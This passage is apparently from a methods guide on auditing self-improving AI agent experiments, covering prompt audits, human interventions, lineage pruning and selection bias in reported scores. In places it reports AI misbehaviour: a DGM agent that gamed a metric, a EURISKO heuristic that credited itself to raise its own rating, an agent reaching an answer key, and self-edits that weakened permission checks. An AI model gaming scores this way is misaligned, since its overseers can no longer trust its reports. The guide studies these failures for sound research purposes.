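| DGM-custom | Rewritten by people | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents, fixed improver | One line, never changed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents | One line, which the run may change | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

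The difference between the original and customised DGM is large and statistically significant on both tasks. With five runs, the usual percentile bootstrap interval for a median spans the lowest to the highest run. If the researchers used that method, every customised run beat every original run, and the best original run on paper review was about as accurate as guessing.

The customised prompt contains less expert knowledge than its name suggests. Its fixed wording doesn't mention papers or robots, although the program inserts a description of the task. On these tasks, the DGM needs a separate task agent alongside the coding agent. The original prompt doesn't include the task agent's code and presents every failure as a GitHub issue with a patch and private tests. The customised prompt replaces those items with the task agent's code, the task description and a report on the results. Much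 of its advantage may come from showing the diagnosing model the program that failed.

The researchers made these changes together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. It also cannot separate the effect of better diagnosis from that of fixing the answer-format fault in paper review, a fault that a report on the results would make easy to spot. The customised DGM's gain on paper review is only 9 points when measured from 0.50, the score for guessing.

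The two tasks are also not independent tests, because the experiment optimised them together. An agent that failed the first round of either task received zero for the remaining training tasks in both. A run that never fixed its answer format for the paper task would therefore have struggled to make progress on the robot task too.

Hyperagents starts its improver with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase at a given location. The improver also receives the location of earlier results and the number of iterations left. The instruction is not enough by itself, since a version with a fixed improver started from the same line and scored 0.0 on paper review. Hyperagents reached higher medians than the customised DGM, but neither difference is statistically significant.

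The full method can write further guidance for itself. In one example, an agent had started accepting 94% of papers. A stored note described this as an over-correction, and the next change added explicit rejection criteria. On these two tasks, a run that could edit its own improver matched what people had achieved by rewriting the prompt. The experiment does not show how much of this result came from the instructions, because Hyperagents can also change the rest of the improver and consult every earlier agent.

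In a follow-up experiment, Zhang and colleagues moved agents from the customised DGM runs to the Olympiad grading task and held the improver fixed. The median gain after 50 iterations was 0.0. They conclude that the earlier gains had depended on the customised instructions and not on a better general ability to improve agents.

### Prompts that evolve

Before Hyperagents, *Promptbreeder* (2023), by Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues, also rewrote the instructions behind its own changes. It evolves task-prompts, which tell a language model how to answer questions in some domain. Mutation-prompts tell the model how to rewrite the task-prompts. Each set of task-prompts is paired with one mutation-prompt, so a mutation-prompt that produces successful task-prompts tends to survive with them.

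The mutation-prompts change as well, according to the rule

M′ = LLM(H + M)

The program joins a *hyper-mutation prompt* to an existing mutation-prompt, and the model's response becomes the new mutation-prompt. People supply the hyper-mutation prompt, the first mutation-prompts, a description of the problem and a list of "thinking styles", short phrases that encourage different ways of approaching a problem. The program creates the first task-prompts by combining the problem description, the first mutation-prompts and the thinking styles.

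The DGM's researchers wrote one diagnosis prompt, which o1 reads for every failed task. In *Promptbreeder*, by contrast, the hand-written mutation-prompts are only a starting point, though later ones descend from them and may keep their ideas. Its fixed instruction is H, which is one level above the mutation-prompts.

An ablation, a comparison run with one part removed, can separate these influences. Freezing the mutation-prompts at their original wording measures what their evolution adds. Replacing the thinking styles with one bland sentence measures what that list contributed. Replacing the initial mutation-prompts in the same way tests whether evolution can recover ideas that people did not supply. Removing only the self-rewriting step would not measure the value of the hand-written material, because both runs would still contain it.

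### Auditing a prompt line by line

The auditor first collects the exact wording of every instruction the program can send to the models. This includes text the code adds for a particular benchmark and goals it assigns at random. If the run can edit its own instructions, the auditor also needs the version used at each iteration.

The next step is to split the text into single instructions and give each one a label:

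- A *task description* states facts that the improver needs and could have found by reading the code.
- *General advice* is something an experienced engineer might have written before seeing any results.
- An *answer-bearing hint* names a feature to build, a fault to fix or the solution to a test task.
- A *patch for a past failure* makes most sense as a response to something that went wrong in an earlier run.

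An instruction can have two labels. Applied to the DGM, the audit might look like this.

| Instruction or item | Label | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool must define two named functions | Task description | Whether the code requires it |
| Make tools work in any repository | General advice | Whether proposals become narrower without it |
| Do not use `while True` loops | General advice, or a patch for a past failure | Whether earlier agents got stuck |
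| Private tests and their results | Answer-bearing hint | Whether children do unusually well on those tasks |
| "Solve empty patches" | Answer-bearing hint, probably also a patch for a past failure | Which agents in the winning lineage received this goal |
| No `minItems` in `edit_line_ranges` | Patch for a past failure and answer-bearing hint | When the line entered the prompt |

Someone who has not yet read the successful patches should do the labeling, because a harmless sentence can look like a hint once the reader knows what the run built. A second person should label the same text independently, and the two should publish their disagreements. For each suspected patch, the auditor then looks for the commit that introduced it and the trial that came before.

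Labels alone do not show whether an instruction made a difference. In Rong He's first controlled study, the revision prompt included an instruction to keep the rules on answer format, which seemed to explain why a planted rule about writing numbers as words survived. Without that instruction, only 1 of 11 revisions overcame the rule, compared with 0 of 11 with it. The test was small, but it suggests that the instruction mattered little.

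An auditor can check the effect of a line in a diagnosis prompt without building or testing a new agent. The auditor gives the diagnosing model saved logs of the seed's failures and asks for proposals, half with the line in the prompt and half without it. To test the `edit_line_ranges` warning, for instance, the auditor would count how many proposals recommend line-range editing. With 50 proposals in each group, a rise from 20% to 50% would be more than three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. The people counting should not know which prompt produced each proposal.

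A line that clearly changes the proposals is worth testing with complete runs, because a different proposal does not always lead to a different score. Each version needs several runs. Zhang and colleagues repeated the DGM three times on Polyglot and found a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. If that estimate is right, comparing three runs with a line and three without it would detect only a difference of about five points or more. That is too coarse for most single lines, so it makes sense to remove all the hints that contain answers together first, and to test them one at a time only if the score drops.

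## Tracking repairs, restarts and changes made during a run

People write the seed and the mutation prompt before a run begins. They intervene during the run when they rerun a failed test, edit a file, raise a spending limit or restore an earlier save. Most published systems allow such interventions. In nearly all of the 1,250 papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed, a program generates the improvement signal, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. An intervention's effect on later scores depends on what it changes.

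### What an intervention can change

When a test server fails, the choice of which tests to rerun can bias the scores. Suppose an agent with a true success rate of 40% takes a 60-task test. Its score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If the operator blames a low score on the server, repeats the test and keeps the better result, the agent gains about 3.6 points on average from luck alone. Under the DGM's selection formula, a rise from 40% to 43.6% increases an agent's weight in parent selection by about 28%, so luck also affects which agents the run builds on. The rerun is neutral if the operator repeats every affected test, whatever its score, and always uses the new result. Changing the tests is more serious because the scores already in the archive then come from a different test. To keep scores comparable, the operator has to retest the seed and every agent that can still become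 a parent.

A person who edits an agent's code passes the change on to all of that agent's descendants. Pointing out a fault can also help a lot, as it did with the faulty instructions in the earlier experiment by Rong He. In another test, he planted bugs in a tool-using agent and restricted the model to editing the module at fault. When the model was given a relevant failure, its edits repaired 90% of the items that the targeted bug had spoiled, compared with 26% when it was given a failure of another type. When the model could rewrite the whole agent, 186 of the 357 working rewrites reproduced the agent exactly. Editing code or pointing out a fault makes little difference if neither the reported agent nor any of its ancestors received the help.

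A new sentence in the mutation prompt affects only the remaining iterations, but it can still change the outcome of the run. Suppose again that a hint raises the rate of a useful proposal from one in 200 to one in 20. Adding the hint halfway through an 80-iteration run raises the chance of getting the proposal at least once in the second half from 18% to 87%. A correction to the prompt is neutral if it leaves the proposals unchanged, which an auditor can check on saved logs.

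Changing the model can matter more than any change to the scaffold. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that rewrites its own code while it runs. On MGSM, a set of math problems in several languages, the agent's final program solved 64.2% when it could use only GPT-3.5. An unrestricted version solved 90.6%, mainly because it called stronger models such as GPT-4o. The agent made that switch itself, but a person who upgrades the model partway through a run can raise the scores in the same way. If a provider withdraws a model and the team has to replace it, the team can restore a fair baseline only by retesting the seed with the new model.

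Budgets include the number of iterations as well as the time and money allowed for each task. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a 15-iteration run in which the score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%. The 53% came at iteration 14, and the best score before that was 47%. A team that had planned 13 iterations and then allowed one more would have gained six points from the extension. The researchers stopped each attempt after five minutes and suspect that this held down the early scores. Much of the initial improvement came from faster and cheaper file editing. Lengthening the time limit midway could have raised the score of an agent that had not improved. Budgets are neutral when people set them in advance and apply them equally to every agent.

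The saved state comprises the archive, its scores, any stored notes and the run's current position. Resuming from the last save after a power cut is about as neutral as an intervention can be. Going back further lets the run repeat iterations whose first results the operator has already seen. Robeyns and colleagues found that early ideas heavily influenced later ones, and that a poor start, such as a fixation on caching open files, often lowered the quality of the proposals that followed. An operator who returned to a save from before the poor idea would have helped the run considerably, even though they only deleted later work and added nothing.

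An intervention can also hinder a run. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of such systems, reports that automated optimisers repeatedly develop ways to recover from stalls. One mechanism detects that the model has used up its reasoning allowance without acting, summarises its progress and prompts it to continue. If a person restarts every stalled agent by hand, the run is less likely to develop that mechanism, and the final agent may stall when nobody is there to restart it.

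### Restoring the procedure or supplying a solution

Some repairs return a run to the state its published rules would have produced without the fault, while others remove an obstacle the agent was supposed to overcome. The fixed boundary between what the agent can edit and what only humans can change helps distinguish the two. A crashed server is on the human side, so the agent could not have repaired it, and fixing it only lets the experiment continue. A bug in the agent's search tool is on the editable side and is part of the problem the agent is meant to solve.

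| What happens | Repair that restores the procedure | Repair that helps the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The test server crashes | Rerun all the interrupted tests | Correct the agent's code during the pause |
| A child can no longer edit files | Discard it, as the rules require | Put the missing function back by hand |
| An agent answers in the wrong format | Count the answers as failures | Add the format to the agent's prompt |
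| An attempt exceeds the time limit because the machine is overloaded | Repeat it on a working machine | Raise the limit from then on |

The same symptom can need different repairs, depending on whether the agent or something outside it is at fault. An attempt can run out of time because the agent reads every file in the repository or because the machine is slow. An answer can fail to register because the agent ignores the required format or because the evaluator's code misreads a valid answer. People therefore need to record the diagnosis as well as the repair.

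A safety stop interrupts a run because the agent is doing, or may be about to do, something harmful. It has little effect on the search if the run later resumes with the same code, prompts, archive and remaining budget, but it becomes steering if the operator also changes how the run continues. Cutting off an agent's access to an answer key it has found is a safety stop, although removing the shortcut changes the scores. If the operator then adds advice on how to solve the tasks properly, that is a separate intervention in the prompt, and it steers the run even though the stop was made for safety.

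### Lenat's morning sessions with EURISKO

Douglas Lenat described a close collaboration of this kind decades before language models could edit code. His program EURISKO stored concepts as "units", records with named slots, one of which held a rating of the concept's worth from 0 to 1,000. Its heuristics, rules of thumb that guided its work, were also units, so the program could modify them and write new ones. Lenat's paper *EURISKO* (1983) describes how he used the program to design a fleet for a national tournament of Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on spaceships. The fleet won in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. In 1982, after the organisers changed the rules, a new EURISKO fleet won again.

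Much of the human work came before the simulations, when Lenat added 146 units by hand to represent the game and supplied an initial fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO then simulated battles between variant fleets, compared winners with losers, and turned the differences into design rules. Its winning 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. That design was not in Lenat's initial fleet, which was much like those of most other entrants, who brought about 20 ships with one huge weapon each.

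Lenat also intervened throughout the search, which took 1,300 hours of computing. Each morning, or after about every 12 hours of machine time, he went through the results, removed heuristics he judged invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. At that rate, he would have held roughly a hundred such sessions. His edits changed the saved state, so the program spent no more time on the heuristics he removed and was influenced more by those he rewarded.

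Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and said neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the significance of most of them. He recognised the significance of the rest, and also noticed errors that EURISKO would have corrected eventually, but only after wasting "inordinate amounts of time".

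This account is candid, but the percentages are Lenat's judgement, and he had no run without the morning sessions to support them. If the program would eventually have found its own errors, he mainly saved it time. That could still have decided the result, because one simulated battle took between two and 30 minutes and the tournament had a fixed date. A contributor to an online discussion, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, thinks the win was probably Lenat's and that EURISKO was simply a tool that ran tedious simulations for him. The contributor offers no new evidence, and this view fits poorly with Lenat's statement that the program came up with the designs. The final fleet can't settle the question because it doesn't show which heuristics he deleted during the run.

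Lenat stored EURISKO's control procedure as units partly so that the program could improve it, but he reports that the program's attempts "always resulted in bugs". He blamed its limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. The heuristics could also fail in subtler ways. Each unit recorded which person or heuristic had created it. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, in a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, describe a heuristic that entered its own name as the creator of other useful heuristics, which would have caused the program to use it more often. This account is secondhand, but it describes a familiar failure, in which a rule raises its own rating without doing better work. A rating system that relies on such records has no obvious way to detect this.

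In mathematics, EURISKO discovered most of its concepts in number theory, and Lenat "hand-smoothed" them afterwards, for example by replacing a valid but slow factoring method with an efficient one. Anyone counting that method as a discovery would need to know whether they were looking at EURISKO's version or Lenat's replacement.

### What readers could not tell about AM

Lenat's earlier program AM, which proposed mathematical concepts by modifying short pieces of LISP code, had already raised this problem. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example of a wider fault in artificial intelligence research. They argued that researchers built large, impressive-looking programs without always stating clearly what theory the programs embodied, which gave others no stable base to build on. They wrote that AM's techniques remained somewhat obscure despite its impressive performance.

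Lenat himself recognized that AM was hard to judge. In *Evaluating AM* (1978), he asked whether to assess what it produced, the quality of the path to it, or the difference between what AM started with and what it finally derived. He also distinguished the concepts AM could produce as it stood from those it might produce after a little tuning. Readers can see where human help begins if a report keeps these two categories separate.

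By 1983 Lenat had a better explanation of AM's success. LISP and mathematics are closely related, so small changes to LISP code that expressed a useful mathematical concept often produced another useful one. When he applied the same operations to heuristics, the new rules were almost always useless or worse. Much of AM's apparent success at discovery had therefore come from his choice, before the program ran, to represent concepts in LISP. He did not fully understand the importance of that choice until he tried the method elsewhere, and even a complete list of interventions would not have revealed it.

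### Agents that break themselves

Modern agents also damage their own code, and their designers usually try to make recovery automatic. Yin and colleagues ran 100 trials of Gödel Agent on MGSM. Four ended unexpectedly, typically because the agent had modified the module that drives its own improvement. In 92 trials, performance dropped at some point and then recovered at least partly. In 14 trials, the final agent performed worse than the initial one.

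Recovery depends on a mechanism that people wrote. When an operation causes an error, the program halts the current sequence of actions, moves on to the next step and passes the error message to the model. Without this mechanism, accuracy on MGSM fell from 64.2% to 49.4%. It works for most faults because the improvement loop is still running and can process the message. If the agent has broken the loop itself, the message can't be processed and the mechanism fails.

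A person who restarted the four trials that crashed could have changed at most four of the 100 outcomes. A person who stepped in whenever the score dropped would have intervened in 92 trials, yet 86 of the 100 finished no worse than they had started. Many of those 92 would have recovered without help, so a falling score is weak evidence that a run needs intervention, and a rise afterward is weak evidence that the intervention worked.

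The run by Robeyns and colleagues shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its SWE-bench score fell from 44% to 27% at iteration 13, then rose to 53% at iteration 14. With 50 tasks, that fall is a little under two standard errors, so it may partly reflect chance. Neither recovery required a person, because the program always uses the best agent in the archive to make the next modification, and modifies that same agent's code. A bad version stays in the archive, but later versions need not descend from it.

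Robeyns and colleagues also automated some of the supervision that a person might provide. By default, a separate call to a language model checks every 30 seconds whether the agent is looping or has strayed from its task. This overseer can message the agent or, after at least one warning, cancel it. The researchers do not describe any human rescue during the run, although they built a web page where people could follow every event.

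People wrote the overseer's instructions before the run, so its actions are not interventions, but the instructions can contain the same knowledge an operator would have used. One instruction covers the case where an agent modifying its own code tries to test its new tools from the running copy, which has not loaded them. The overseer must immediately step in and tell the agent to launch a fresh copy or write a test script. This reads like a patch for a failure in an earlier trial, and a count of human actions during the run would not include it.

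### A scaffold that a developer changed and then froze

In the Gemini Plays Pokémon project of 2025, the developer kept changing the scaffold during the first run but made no changes during the second. Joel Zhang, who was independent of Google, had written the scaffold to connect Gemini 2.5 Pro to the game Pokémon Blue. The agent was not self-modifying, since only Zhang changed the scaffold. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) gives a completion time of 813 hours for the first run and 406.5 hours for the second, which used the final scaffold throughout.

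The second figure is easier to interpret because a single description of the scaffold covers the whole run. To repeat the first run, someone would need to know which version was active at each hour. The 406.5-hour difference does not measure the value of the changes, because the first run received its later improvements only after it had completed much of the game, and because one run of each kind cannot show how much completion times vary.

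The frozen scaffold also reflected what the developer had learned from watching the model struggle with this game. The second run shows that the finished agent could complete Pokémon Blue without further changes. To show that it could cope with an unfamiliar game, the developer would have needed to freeze the scaffold and then switch games. The same applies to a self-modifying run that restarts from a repaired seed.

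### When a fault disappears without human help

An intervention adds little if the loop would soon have removed the fault by itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied when loops do this. They had language models repeatedly edit small programs that must check permissions before acting, usually to make them cheaper to run. Each run began with a correct program. The researchers also changed the conditions partway through, but they chose the change, its timing and the strategies to compare before their pilot, and applied the same change to every strategy. Readers can therefore account for this change, unlike an improvised repair.

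A typical fault came from a reasonable attempt to avoid repeated checks. The founder program checked the user's permission before every protected action. An edited version stored the result and checked again only when the user's access token changed, and it passed all the tests. The researchers then introduced delegated permissions, which someone else could withdraw without changing the token. The edited version kept acting after permission was withdrawn, while the founder still behaved correctly.

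Such a fault was much more likely to persist when a run kept its old scores. One experiment used the DGM's own functions for choosing parents, updating the archive and scoring, together with the controller of another system, OpenEvolve. It followed 48 runs for 60 edits, splitting each into two versions after edit 20. One version kept the scores from before the change, and the other retested the archived programs. At the end, 22 of the 48 runs with old scores still selected an unsafe program, although every affected archive contained a correct one, while no retested run selected an unsafe program. On a separate set of tests with new combinations of events, retesting reduced the number of unsafe programs from 25 to 3.

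In these runs, updating the scores replaced the faulty program before the model had written any new code. A person who updated the scores during an ordinary run would intervene decisively without editing the agent, and the change would look like routine maintenance.

A fault can also persist when the tests detect it. At each generation, the program in use competes with two edited versions of itself. Under one common rule, the outcome is

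w(g) = the best program in A(g), or w(g − 1) if A(g) is empty

Here w(g) is the program in use after generation g, and A(g) is the set of competitors that pass the current tests. If none passes, the program that has just failed stays in use. To isolate the effect of this rule, the researchers compared it with an alternative that returns to the founder. They started from 42 faulty programs and gave both rules identical proposals. All the competitors failed in six cases with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor and in eight with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In all 14 cases, the original rule left the unsafe program running, while the alternative restored safety.

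The choice of code to edit also affected whether faults were repaired. With three weaker editors, the researchers started from the same 42 faulty programs and compared editing the faulty version with editing the founder. After six generations, 14 programs were still unsafe when the model kept editing the faulty version, compared with one when it went back to the founder. Most of the difference came from one editor, Qwen3 Coder. Stronger models repaired most faults from either starting point.

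A run can recover without intervention only if the current tests detect the fault, the archive contains a working alternative or the improver can write one, and the selection rule then uses it. An outsider can check these conditions when an operator says that a run would have recovered anyway. If the tests do not cover the fault, or if the selection rule still favors the faulty agent because of its old scores, waiting longer is unlikely to help, and the person who intervened probably did change the outcome.

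These experiments cover small permission-checking programs that were correct at the start, so returning to the founder lost only the savings made since. In a DGM run, returning to the seed would discard most of the gain. The safer rules could still allow improvement. In the main experiment, runs that tested every program in full, or returned to an earlier program that passed the current tests, ended with correct programs that cost over 43% less to run than their founders, not counting testing. A team that writes such a rule before the run will have fewer rescues to explain.

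## Checking which lineages and runs were kept

Deleting an agent can change the outcome of a run without changing any code, because the surviving agents receive the attempts that would have gone to the deleted one. A reader who sees only the survivors also doesn't know how many failures came before them. Similarly, if a team completes ten runs and publishes one, the published archive doesn't show that the other nine existed.

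### Pruning by rule and pruning by hand

Outsiders can check a pruning rule if they can use it and the saved test results to work out exactly which agents the program removed. The rule must also have been written before the scores existed. A rule to drop any lineage that gained less than five points in ten iterations would read the same whether a team planned it in advance or a researcher wrote it after noticing one disappointing lineage. Only a dated file or commit can show which happened. When a person decides case by case, as Lenat did with EURISKO's heuristics, nobody can recompute the decisions. The best available evidence is then a note of what the person removed and what they had seen at the time.

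Outsiders can check whether the DGM followed its rule of keeping every child that compiles and can still edit code. In the main SWE-bench run, 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) passed. Zhang and colleagues also ran one version without the archive and one with a fixed improver, and in each of those only 26 of 80 (32.5%) passed. The main archive should therefore contain 41 agents besides the seed. If it contains fewer, something other than the stated rule removed some.

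Zhang and colleagues take the higher survival rate as evidence that both the archive and self-improvement help. Chance would rarely produce a gap of 15 agents if every child were an independent trial, but the children in a run share ancestors, so one early fault can ruin many of them. The figures also come from a single run of each version.

The DGM's rule is also lenient, and a stricter one did worse. In another comparison, Zhang and colleagues always used the highest-scoring agent as the parent, so every other lineage stagnated. That version scored 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on Polyglot, compared with 50.0% and 38.0% for the standard DGM. The two SWE-bench scores may come from different numbers of tasks, because 39.7% is not a possible score on 200 tasks but does match 23 out of 58. The best agent in that run therefore probably fell just short of the 40% threshold for the 200-task test.

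Pruning lineages by hand can greatly raise or lower the chance of an important improvement, depending on how well the researcher can recognise a productive lineage. Suppose four lineages share the last 40 iterations of a run equally, and only one of them can produce an important improvement, with a 5% chance on each attempt. Its ten attempts give it a 40% chance of producing at least one. If the researcher deletes the other three lineages, the productive one gets all 40 attempts and the chance rises to 87%. If the researcher deletes the productive lineage instead, the chance falls to zero.

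### How well a score predicts an agent's descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's current test score is a poor basis for that judgement. They ran three systems: the DGM, the self-improving coding agent by Robeyns and colleagues, and their own Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM). After each run, they correlated every agent's score with the best score among its descendants. A correlation of 1 would make an agent's score a perfect guide to its best descendant's score, and 0 would make it useless as a guide.

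HGM uses a different guide. It judges an agent by its *clade*, which consists of the agent and all its descendants, and pools their test results:

estimate = tests passed in the clade / all tests taken in the clade

For the comparison, Wang and colleagues left out the agent itself and the branch containing its best descendant, so that the estimate did not include the result it was supposed to predict. They calculated each correlation twice, once giving more weight to estimates based on more tests and once counting all agents equally.

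| Run and guide | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, equal | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, agent's own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Robeyns and colleagues' agent, own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| HGM, clade estimate | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The correlations for agents' own scores are weak, between 0.27 and 0.44. If the scores are jointly normal, the lower-scoring of two agents would have the higher-scoring best descendant 35% to 41% of the time. A strict cut could have removed the DGM's winning lineage, for example, because two agents in it scored below their parents.

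The advantage of the clade estimate is less certain. On SWE-bench, its lead over the DGM's estimate shrinks from 0.49 to 0.11 when all agents count equally. The systems also produced different trees, so these figures don't compare the two estimates on the same agents. HGM's best agent solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the DGM's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The difference in computing time was clearer, with HGM using 517 CPU-hours and the DGM 1,231.

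Small tests probably explain part of the weak correlations, because noisy scores hide any real relationship. But a researcher deciding whether to cut a lineage has only the noisy score, and a new lineage has no descendants whose scores could be pooled. Wang and colleagues also noticed that many agents scored well on their first ten tasks and then dropped quickly. They attribute this to easy tasks finishing sooner when tests run in parallel. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 tasks, but anyone comparing agents on unfinished tests before then would favour the newest ones.

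Agents with similar scores are particularly hard to rank. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of agents whose scores on 300 tasks differed by three points or less. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate each agent's full score from 60 tasks. When they chose the tasks at random and separately for each agent, the estimates ranked the pair correctly 63% of the time. Giving both agents the same, more informative tasks raised this to 73%.

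People who cut low-scoring lineages early will therefore often cut productive ones, and may lower the final result as easily as raise it. Early pruning alone is not evidence of an inflated gain. But a researcher who has read the agents' code, or remembers which ideas worked in an earlier run, could choose much better than someone who sees only the scores. That would be a larger human contribution, though the deletion would look the same in the archive.

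Some newer systems mix lineages instead of keeping them as separate chains. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes *Group-Evolving Agents* as combining material from different branches of the tree. Deleting one lineage in such a system can also remove material that other lineages would have used.

### Reporting a disqualified lineage

Sometimes people have a good reason to remove a high-scoring agent. Zhang and colleagues found one that had gamed a metric. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that they could identify it because the archive recorded every change. Disqualifying such an agent is still a human decision made after seeing a score, though it rarely looks suspicious because it usually lowers the reported gain.

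A useful report gives the agent's original score, the behaviour that disqualified it and whether the team had prohibited that behaviour before the run. It also says how many iterations went into the lineage and what happened to the descendants. Some descendants may have inherited the disqualifying behaviour and others only useful code, so blocking that behaviour in the evaluator and retesting them all is fairer than deleting the whole branch.

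The team should check the rest of the archive in the same way, including the seed. People tend to inspect the top scorers most closely, so a weaker agent may keep the points it gained from the same trick. If people remove the lineage halfway through the run, other agents get its remaining attempts, which would be wasted if people waited until the end. Publishing the best score with and without the lineage shows readers how much removing it changed the result.

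### Why the best agent's score is too high

Even without any cheating or human pruning, choosing the top scorer overstates what the run achieved. An agent that can solve half of all tasks of some kind will not solve exactly 30 in every set of 60. The standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 points

Averaging scores tends to cancel these errors, but taking the highest score does not, because the top-scoring agent is likely to have been lucky. If 41 agents all had a true success rate of 50% and independent errors, the highest score would average about 64%.

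Agents in a real run differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the rest. Leaving out any error that all the agents share, it is

overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here e is the standard deviation of the measurement errors and s is the standard deviation of the agents' true abilities. The constant κ is the expected maximum of a set of draws from a standard normal distribution, with one draw per agent: 1.03 for four agents, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.17 for 41. If e and s are both 6.5 points, the highest-scoring of 41 agents scores about 10 points too high on average.

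The error may be smaller than 6.5 points when all the agents take the same test. If an agent solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, repeating the test gives a standard error of only 3.9 points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this variation in 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. Scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. If that figure is for all 500 tasks, it corresponds to about 4.3 points on 60 tasks. The DGM used a temperature of 1.0. An agent can also happen to suit the tasks in the test, and repeating the same test won't reveal that.

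Hu and Tang measured the total effect in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version. They then tested the final instructions on 600 other tasks. When the loop used 16 tasks to choose between versions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those tasks than on the others. With 256 tasks, the difference was 1 to 5 points. With 64, close to the DGM's 60, it averaged 7.2 points after subtracting the difference already present for the starting instructions. These loops changed instructions instead of code and kept only one version at a time, so the figure indicates the likely size of the effect but can't be used to correct the DGM's scores.

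Noisy scores seem to harm the reported result more than the search. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting changes, and none reliably produced a better final version. Luo and colleagues found that agents improved almost as well when each new one took only part of the test, but choosing the final agent required more testing. The simplest remedy is to test the first and last versions on tasks the run never used. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 such tasks removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

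The DGM's design partly provides this protection on SWE-bench. Only strong candidates take the 200-task test, which has a standard error of about 3.5 points. But the 200 tasks include the 60 used to select those candidates. If luck added 10 points to the score on those 60, it adds 3 points to the score on all 200. The score on the other 140 tasks would be a less biased estimate.

### Why the Polyglot gain shrank

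On Polyglot, the DGM gained 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search and 16.5 points on the full benchmark. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so this comparison understates the difference between the gains on tasks used in the search and on the rest. If the initial and final agents each solved as many of the 50 as they had during the search, the number solved among the other 175 tasks rose from 25 to 50, a gain of 14.3 points.

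Choosing a lucky agent is one explanation for the difference, but there are others:

- The 50 tasks may contain more problems of the kind that the new tools help with. The seed's scores of 14.0% and 14.2% show only that the two sets were about equally hard for the seed.
- The changes may suit the 50 tasks in particular, because o1 diagnosed failures on them.
- The model's answers vary, so either agent could have had a good or bad day on the full benchmark.
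- With so few tasks, ordinary sampling error is large. If the results are independent, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of about nine points.

Because of the last item, a difference of this size needs no special explanation, and the figures cannot show how much selection contributed. Testing several archived agents on the other 175 tasks would help. If the top scorer's score dropped much more than the scores of agents from the middle of the archive, selection would be the most likely cause.

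### Choosing which run to report

The same arithmetic applies when a team picks the best of several runs. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, the best of three runs scores on average about 1.9 points above the mean, and the best of ten about 3.5 points above it.

Zhang and colleagues do not appear to have done this. They report a mean of 40.7% for three Polyglot runs, while their headline score is 38.0%. If each run was scored on 50 tasks, its score must be a multiple of two percentage points, and the only three scores that match the reported mean and standard deviation are 38, 42 and 42. The headline run was therefore probably the lowest of the three. Even if it was a fourth run, its score is below the average of the others.

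These figures also make it unlikely that choosing a run could explain most of a 24-point gain. It matters far more when comparing methods, where leads of two or three points are common. Both conclusions depend on the 2.3-point estimate, which is rough. With three normally distributed results, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 1.2 to 14.5 points. The repeats also cover only Polyglot, so they don't show how much SWE-bench runs vary.

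Scores are far from normally distributed when some runs fail completely. On paper review, for instance, the original DGM usually scored zero, although its best run did about as well as guessing. Publishing only that run would have hidden the failures.

Wang and colleagues set a good example by keeping a failed run in their comparison. Their SWE-bench run of Robeyns and colleagues' agent hit repeated errors after 360 of the planned 800 test attempts. They published its score of 50.0% and wrote "infinite loop" in place of its running time.

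### Preliminary and abandoned runs

Preliminary runs can influence a result without adding a lucky score to it. The DGM's 40% threshold came from preliminary runs, but its results came from a separate main run. Scores are biased upward when a team tries several versions and publishes the best score it already has. If five equally good designs each get one run, the best score will be about 2.7 points above the average, using the same standard deviation. This bias disappears if the team reruns the winning design and publishes the new score whatever it is. The design may still suit the test tasks unusually well, unless the final run uses new ones.

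Papers seldom report how many preliminary runs were done. Zhang and colleagues mention preliminary runs when they explain the threshold, but don't give a number. Ten full DGM runs on SWE-bench would cost about $220,000 and take 20 weeks one after another, so a large number of unreported full runs is unlikely. Polyglot tests and shorter trials on either benchmark cost far less, so cost is much weaker evidence against unreported runs of those kinds.

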